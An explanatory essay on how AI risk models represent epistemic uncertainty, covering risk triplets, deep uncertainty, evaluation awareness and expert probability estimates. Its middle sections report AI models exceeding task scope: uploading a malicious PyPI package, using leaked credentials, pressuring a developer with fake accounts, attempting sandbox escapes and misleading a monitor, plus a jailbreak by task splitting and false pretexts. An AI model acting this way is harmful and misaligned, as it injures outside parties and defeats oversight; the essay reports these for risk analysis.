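# Epistemic uncertainty in deploying advanced AI systems, and how risk models should represent it

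## What a risk estimate is, and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release before seeing how people will use it. Risk assessment informs that decision by estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. There is little or no record of the most serious harms, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI system's help, from which to estimate how often they would occur. Most of the uncertainty in estimates of these harms is therefore epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Specialists disagree about how a risk estimate should express this uncertainty.

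A board member might ask how likely a company's newly trained model is to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, answered a question of this kind in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already changed the rating in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. It also wrote then that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

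A board member could not tell from the word "low" which numbers it covers, or whether Anthropic now thought a catastrophe more likely or held the same best guess with less confidence. An outsider can also reject the support for a rating without having a rival figure. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 argument did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

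### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Safety engineers often start from a definition that two risk consultants proposed in the early years of nuclear risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each scenario s therefore comes with a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

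R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A table with invented figures for an imaginary AI model shows how the definition works. It treats the three scenarios as mutually exclusive.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Damage | Probability × damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang uses the model for large-scale fraud | 0.2 | $10 million | $2 million | 0.21002 |
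| An intruder uses it to shut down a hospital network | 0.01 | $200 million | $2 million | 0.01002 |
| An attacker uses it to start an epidemic | 0.00002 | $100 billion | $2 million | 0.00002 |

Many engineers multiply the two quantities and treat the product as the risk. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* presents this expected damage, in euros per year, alongside the triplet, which it calls the more general definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. All three rows of the table have the same product, yet few regulators would treat them alike. The last column keeps information that is lost in the multiplication. Plotting that column against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick named a risk curve, and they took the curve, rather than its average, to be the risk.

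They also distinguished risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it exists whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Their example was the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it but a much greater risk to someone in a rowboat than to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. With AI, the hazard is often a capability, such as skill at finding software flaws. A pathway is a chain of events leading from the hazard to a harm. For example, an intruder gets past the model's safeguards, the model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the intruder turns the flaw into a working attack, the hospital's staff notice too late, and patients go without treatment.

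A risk model describes pathways to harm and estimates how likely and how harmful they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that both parts are necessary. Describing scenarios keeps the estimates from leaving pathways out, and the estimates give decision-makers something to weigh. The paper also finds that published work on AI risk largely stops at measuring what AI models can do. A high score on a hacking test, for example, describes the hazard and is an input to a risk model, but someone still has to estimate who would use the skill, against whom, and with what success.

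### Probability as a degree of belief

The 0.00002 in the table cannot come from counting, because nobody has released this model 50,000 times and counted the epidemics that followed. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem by giving separate names to two ideas that had long shared one. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a numerical measure of a person's state of knowledge, which most writers now call subjective probability.

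They gave the second idea a fixed meaning by using a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Before a blindfold draw, everyone has the same degree of confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that degree of confidence. An analyst who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 2 per cent is as confident of it as of drawing one of the first twenty coupons. The statement has a clear meaning even though the event can happen only once. It is hard to check, however, because a year without a catastrophe is the likely outcome under an estimate of either 2 per cent or 0.002 per cent.

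A probability can be subjective without being arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, held that two rational people with the same total information must assign the same probability, though people with different information may reasonably differ. They recalled a case in Los Angeles where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The owner would have said that reaching in carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it did. A developer that can inspect a model's internals and an outside researcher who cannot may likewise assign different probabilities without either reasoning badly. But Jaynes's rule describes an ideal reasoner, and it does little to explain why two real experts disagree after reading the same documents.

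### Two coins

The two ideas work together when someone is unsure about a frequency. Take one coin that everyone knows to be fair, and a second coin with an unknown bias, where every long-run share of heads between 0 and 1 seems equally credible. If φ is that long-run share and f(φ) describes how credible each value of it is, the probability of heads on the next flip is the average

P(heads) = ∫ φ f(φ) dφ

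and it comes to 50 per cent for both coins. For the fair coin, all the uncertainty is aleatory: it comes from chance variation, which remains even for someone who understands the process completely. The word derives from the Latin *alea*, for dice, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains, and "epistemic" from the Greek word for knowledge. The second coin adds epistemic uncertainty about its bias to the chance in each flip.

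New evidence can change the probability of heads for the coin of unknown bias, but not for the fair coin. Suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten flips. The probability of heads on the next flip stays at 50 per cent for the fair coin but rises to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75 per cent, for the other. This calculation uses Laplace's rule, which follows from treating all biases as equally credible at the start. If the second coin instead gives 500 heads in 1,000 flips, its probability of heads is 50 per cent, as it was before any flips, but the standard deviation of the belief about its bias has fallen from 29 percentage points to under 2. The next flip is still a matter of chance, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out with a similar coin. Even before any flips, the coins differ on questions about more than one toss. The chance of ten heads in a row is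 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the coin of unknown bias, because that coin may heavily favour heads.

Kaplan and Garrick used the same structure in their definition of risk. They replaced each scenario's single probability with a probability distribution over its frequency, which turned one risk curve into a family of curves. An analyst can then say, for example, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the true frequency is no higher than a particular value.

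This also shows how an increase in uncertainty can raise a risk rating. Suppose analysts are sure that a catastrophe has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. After a worrying incident, they give that figure a probability of 90 per cent and give the remaining 10 per cent to a frequency of 1 in 1,000. They should now state a probability of 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200. This is about eleven times the old figure, although the value they consider most credible has not changed. A reader of a verbal rating cannot check whether the analysts reasoned this way.

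Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on the model an analyst chooses. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it would land better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatory would count as epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) allows an exception for processes such as radioactive decay, where physical law makes the outcome random. An AI model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000 is more like the coin. Its developer may treat the failures as random until someone finds what triggers them.

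More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right data, a condition that textbooks often leave out when they define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. In everyday terms, a hidden switch is either on or off. Every observation in the laboratory is a fair coin flip regardless of the switch's position, while every observation outside the laboratory matches it. One outside observation is therefore enough to determine the switch's position, but no number of laboratory observations is. Mixing in a few outside observations helps only if the sample is large enough to include some. If they make up one in 10,000, a sample of a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can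 remove and a part that only data from another source can remove. A developer whose tests differ from real use in some way that matters would face the second kind, and rerunning the tests would not reduce it.

### Parameters, structure and gaps

Nuclear regulators classify epistemic uncertainty by where it enters a risk model. The nuclear industry's standard form of risk model is the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes three types of epistemic uncertainty.

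Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a number in the model. If 3 of 20 novices complete a difficult laboratory step with an AI system's help, the observed success rate is 15 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. Testing more participants would narrow the interval. Analysts usually express parameter uncertainty as a probability distribution over the number's possible values.

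Structural uncertainty, which the commission's guidance calls model uncertainty, means not knowing whether the model connects causes and effects correctly. One of the guidance's examples is a cooling system that may need one working pump or two. Suppose there are two pumps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. If the system needs only one, it fails when both pumps fail, and the probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If it needs both, the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent. The answers differ by a factor of about 200, and further testing of the individual pumps would not show which is correct. Structural uncertainty also arises when an analyst assumes that an attacker must complete five steps, but the AI system may offer a way around one of them.

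Completeness uncertainty comes from what a risk model leaves out. Analysts know about some gaps, such as earthquakes missing from a plant's assessment. Other gaps are failures that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating its frequency from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. Drouin and colleagues, by contrast, hold that no analysis can address a failure mechanism nobody knows about, and they rely on safety margins, layered defences and monitoring instead.

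The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter's value can amount to a small change in the model's form.

### Deep uncertainty

In all these cases the analyst can at least write down a model and argue about its parts. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that this is not always possible. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the chances, by calculation as with dice or from statistics as with fire insurance, and "uncertainty" for cases too unlike others to measure, including most important business decisions.

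In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, gave deep uncertainty its usual definition in their work on long-term policy. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put in it, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, because each party may have a definite probability in mind while the group has none it can act on together. Better forecasts would not settle a dispute over how to weigh a small chance of mass death against the benefits of a medical tool. Some analysts also distinguish degrees of deep uncertainty. People may be able to rank possible futures by likelihood without attaching numbers, or list them without being able to rank them, or be unable to list them at all.

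Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, place general-purpose AI systems in this category because people can adapt them to tasks their makers never planned for. They observe that anyone can foresee that some users will defeat a model's safeguards to write malicious software, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to that before large-scale release. Kaplan and Garrick would have answered that subjective probability is meant for exactly those cases where data are thin.

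People in the debate over AI hold five competing views of how a risk model should handle epistemic uncertainty. The first is that experts should state a probability and work to improve it. The second is that analysts should build the risk up from a causal model with a probability distribution on every part. The third is that analysts should report ignorance separately from probability. The fourth is that such probabilities should not guide policy, and the fifth is that uncertainty calls for safety margins or guarantees. People who hold these views disagree over whether a number that rests mainly on judgement is informative enough to act on and, if it is not, what should accompany or replace it.

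## Why the risks of advanced AI are hard to estimate

Estimates of the risk from an advanced AI system are uncertain for at least seven reasons. Developers can reduce some of this uncertainty by testing a model longer before releasing it, but no amount of testing would remove all of it.

### No record of catastrophes

Nobody has yet used an AI system to start an epidemic, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. A clean record reveals little about events this rare. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

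P(none) = e^(−λT)

If AI catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T, so by the usual 95 per cent standard, T years without a catastrophe rule out only rates higher than about 3/T. ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, is four years old, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 50,000 a year would take about 150,000 years without a catastrophe, and AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

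Nuclear engineers once faced a similar problem with reactor accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke an accident into smaller, observable failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

AI developers have begun to count smaller failures too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work in tests, training and other settings. It found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one per 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious. Anthropic had earlier searched only the roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. The rates differ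 by a factor of about 2,500, presumably because most transcripts in the larger set gave the model no comparable opportunity.

More testing before release would provide more data on small failures, but it would not show how often they grow into catastrophes. That estimate would still depend on judgement.

### Training without a blueprint

The nuclear method works because engineers know a reactor's parts and how each can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An optimisation procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model fits its training data, and Touzet and colleagues describe the result as "grown". Because developers do not design the model part by part, nobody has a blueprint from which to derive what it will do.

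Even a developer with full access can fail to explain a model's behaviour afterwards. Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 was prone to biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing a task, but found no single root cause. An automated classifier flagged mild forms of this in 2.0 per cent of Mythos 5's late training episodes and 2.7 per cent of those of a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Yet Mythos 5 showed more biased reasoning in simulated stress tests, averaging about 4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.7 for Opus 5. The comparison is rough because the two models trained on different mixes of tasks.

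Ordinary testing shows what a model does under the tested conditions, but not why. Experiments on the training process can reveal some of the causes. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task. That version carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while eight regular Claude models never did. Developers can run such experiments before release, but they learn only about the causes they think to investigate.

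### From a benchmark score to harm

Zanotti and colleagues divide risk, as disaster planners do, into hazard, exposure (the people and things that could suffer harm) and vulnerability (how easily the hazard harms them). A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, measures only part of the hazard. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published one such benchmark, the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions within their own specialities.

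A risk model needs a measure of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system. Hong and colleagues measured something close to it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus from its genetic material.

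Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, though chance could explain even that gap. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

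A trial with four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of that interval on a logarithmic scale. But it would not show how much the same model helps a trained team with months to spend, or whether such a team could complete the later steps of an attack.

### Tests that differ from use

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic looks for this in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of its transcripts, compared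 with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. An online summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* gives about 29 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview, but it uses a different criterion, counting transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

How far this distorts a risk estimate depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of transcripts, and the model always behaves well in the 43 per cent where it recognises the test. If recognition is spread evenly, the rate in the remaining transcripts is 0.01/0.57, or about 1.8 per cent, which is a small correction. But *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview mentioned testing mainly in scenarios that were the most extreme or were built to look like tests. If a model recognised 95 per cent of the scenarios that gave it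 a chance to do serious harm, and behaved well in all of those it recognised, the audit would understate its misbehaviour in such situations by a factor of 20. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no information about how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model may behave worse when it believes it is being tested. All four incidents found in Anthropic's search happened during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly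 described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they reasoned selectively and acted recklessly in pursuit of a task. Its audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. None of its earlier cybersecurity tests had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

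Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A risk model cannot treat these percentages as rates of harmful action in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise outside tests. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

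The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw similar behaviour in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). XenoSpectrum adds that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training would be a reason to expect better behaviour after release, but recognising the test would not.

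A different kind of test might settle that disagreement, but repeating the same tests could not, just as more laboratory observations could not reveal the position of Young's hidden switch. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release checks, though it says designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. To apply an old result to a new model, an analyst has to extrapolate from a trend, and Anthropic's simulations show that such trends can be unreliable. The table lists models roughly from oldest to newest. It gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the simulated PyPI scenario, and the share of runs on other coding tasks in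 which it tried to leave its sandbox, a closed computing environment.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and published its report on Mythos 5.1 that September. Nobody would have expected 82 per cent from Mythos 5 based on the results from the four oldest models. The two measures also give conflicting results for the newest models. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it had a higher rate of severely harmful actions than three of the four oldest models.

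More testing can reduce this uncertainty directly, because a developer can rerun an automated test on every new model. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat. By the time researchers finish and analyze a three-month trial, most users may have stopped using the model it tested.

### People who adapt

Attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. To get past the safeguards, the group's operators split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

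A user can defeat a safeguard that looks strong in a test just by trying repeatedly. If the safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent after about 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user after the tenth, so the outcome depends on how both the user and the company respond.

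AI agents can look for ways around defences. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A risk estimate based on the 1 per cent figure would be wrong once Anthropic fixed the monitor, and one based on the higher figure could be wrong once attackers learned of the fix.

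Jackson and colleagues find that the main frameworks for quantifying cybersecurity risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. Developers can uncover many of a model's weaknesses by hiring people to attack it before release, but these tests cannot show what millions of users will try later, because most of those users have not yet decided.

### What outsiders cannot see

Some facts that bear on a risk estimate are known only to the developer. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 argument. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of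 their conclusions. However, they could not check the report against the underlying transcripts.

Access to a developer's records and employees helps outsiders estimate risk, while further testing by the developer helps them only if it shares the results. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found material its first search had missed, including the fourth incident.

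### Answers that arrive too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that people cannot expect to resolve several fundamental debates about AI until it is too late to change course, and that AI development should therefore pause now. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, but claims no precision for this figure and uses it to convey that these debates remain unresolved. Other specialists give very different figures. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving argues that an AI system would need four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. Irving considers these very close to what AI companies deliberately train for.

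A developer can reduce some of the uncertainty in a risk estimate before deciding whether to release a model. It can measure how much a finished model helps novices in a laboratory, rerun old tests on new models, build more realistic tests, and let outsiders examine the evidence. Some of this takes months, but the developer can delay the release until the results are in.

Irving's argument is stronger for systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Developers want to know whether such a system would still behave well if it could successfully resist correction. Current models can't do that, so their good behaviour is weak evidence. Irving expects behaviour to change in kind once a system can resist correction, and if that is right, a disaster might be the first conclusive observation.

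This depends on whether dangerous behaviour first appears in milder forms that people notice and correct. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for each answer. Anthropic had already seen selective reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after describing it as unethical. The harm was small enough for the company to study the failure and test later models for it. But the audits before release had not revealed how severe the failure could be, and nobody has established how much of the later improvement is due to models recognising that they are being tested.

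A pause in development would not by itself supply the missing evidence, because no one would be building the systems that could provide it. Its value would depend on whether researchers could use the time to learn about those systems in other ways, such as by explaining how training produces particular behaviour or proving which training methods can fail.

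## The view that experts should state a probability and improve it

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when evidence about catastrophes is this thin. Some specialists think the best-informed people should state a probability anyway, publish it with their reasons, and revise it as they learn more. They argue that anyone who makes the decision relies on some estimate, and that others can criticise and improve an estimate only if they can see it. The figure they argue about most is p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

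### Estimates hidden in decisions

Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth B, and that a catastrophe would cost L. If p is the probability that the release causes the catastrophe, the release does more good than harm on average only when

p × L < B, or p < B/L

If releasing a model would bring benefits of $10 billion and risk a loss of $1 trillion, the benefits exceed the expected loss only if p is below 1 per cent. A developer deciding whether to release the model therefore makes at least an implicit judgement about whether p is below that limit. Carlsmith (2021) makes the general point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast. If the experts state their probability, a board can check whether its decision matches what they believe.

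However, a developer's decision shows only whether its estimate of p is above or below the limit, and only if the developer counts everyone's losses. A company that ignored harm to outsiders might release the model even if it believed that p was 5 per cent.

Experts could also state the risk in words, but readers could not tell which probabilities the words cover, as with Anthropic's rating of "low". In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. They had all approved the phrase, but their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave a similarly vague warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human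 extinction warning*).

### Coherence

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti separately argued that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. The argument treats a degree of belief as a price, so someone who gives an event a probability of 10 per cent should think $10 a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

Suppose an expert gives a 10 per cent probability to a major AI-enabled cyberattack next year and 80 per cent to no such attack. A bettor can buy a ticket on each outcome from the expert for $10 + $80 = $90. One ticket is certain to pay $100, so the expert loses $10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities had added up to more than 100 per cent, the bettor could have made a sure profit by selling the expert both tickets instead.

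Few experts would make that mistake, but detailed scenarios can lead them into a similar one. An expert might give 10 per cent to a major attack of any kind and 12 per cent to a major attack on a hospital, because the hospital is easier to picture. A bettor then sells the expert the hospital ticket for $12 and buys the general ticket from the expert for $10. If attackers hit a hospital, both tickets pay $100, the payouts cancel out, and the expert loses $2. The expert also loses $2 if there is no attack, and $102 if the attack is on something else.

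Avoiding a Dutch book does not make an estimate accurate. One person can give a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 per cent and another 25 per cent, and both are coherent if each assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe. The Dutch book argument also assumes that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Someone who would pay at most $2 for a ticket, and sell it for no less than $30, avoids a Dutch book without committing to a single probability. Defenders of a single number reply that a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and a wide gap between the two prices does not help it choose.

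### Scores that reward honest reports

Forecasters may shade their numbers to look bold or to avoid blame. A well-designed scoring rule removes the incentive to do so. The best-known one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

score = (r − o)²

where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports r can expect an average score of

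q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and (r − q)² is smallest when r equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 10 per cent expects a score of 0.09 for reporting 10 per cent, 0.10 for reporting zero and 0.13 for reporting 30 per cent.

Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the distance between r and o, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.18 for an honest report and a better score, 0.10, for reporting zero. Forecasters would therefore have an incentive to report zero for every risk they thought less likely than not.

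Even a scoring rule that normally rewards honest probabilities fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. A forecaster who expects a score only if humanity survives does best by reporting a probability of zero. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by scoring people on questions that resolve sooner, but good scores on those questions are only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

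### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote the best-known attempt to justify a single probability. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

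| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
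| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic reduction in how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise.

Critics can dispute the reasons behind each number. Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work without any one of them planning strategically. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first, and thought people might respond in time. He gave the fifth 40 per cent because even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of all of humanity being disempowered.

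A reader who disagrees with one of the estimates can change it and see the effect. Someone now certain that developers will be able to build such systems can replace the first 65 per cent with 100, which raises the result to 7.9 per cent. Also raising the probability of the third premise from 40 to 55 per cent would bring the result to 10.9 per cent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to above 10 per cent. The note does not give new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of those estimates changed.

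Carlsmith asked readers not to give the figures too much weight. The premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and most of the friends and colleagues Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Some critics object to multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives 4.6 per cent, but conceded that the original six would probably still influence someone used to thinking in terms of them.

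### Eight weeks of debate

If argument improves probabilities, we might expect well-informed people who disagree to move closer after arguing at length. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 22 people and divided them equally into a sceptical group and a concerned group. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who had excelled in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

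The participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited events outside the project, namely the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

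Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Forecasts about AI's abilities do not seem to explain it either, because the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent.

The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

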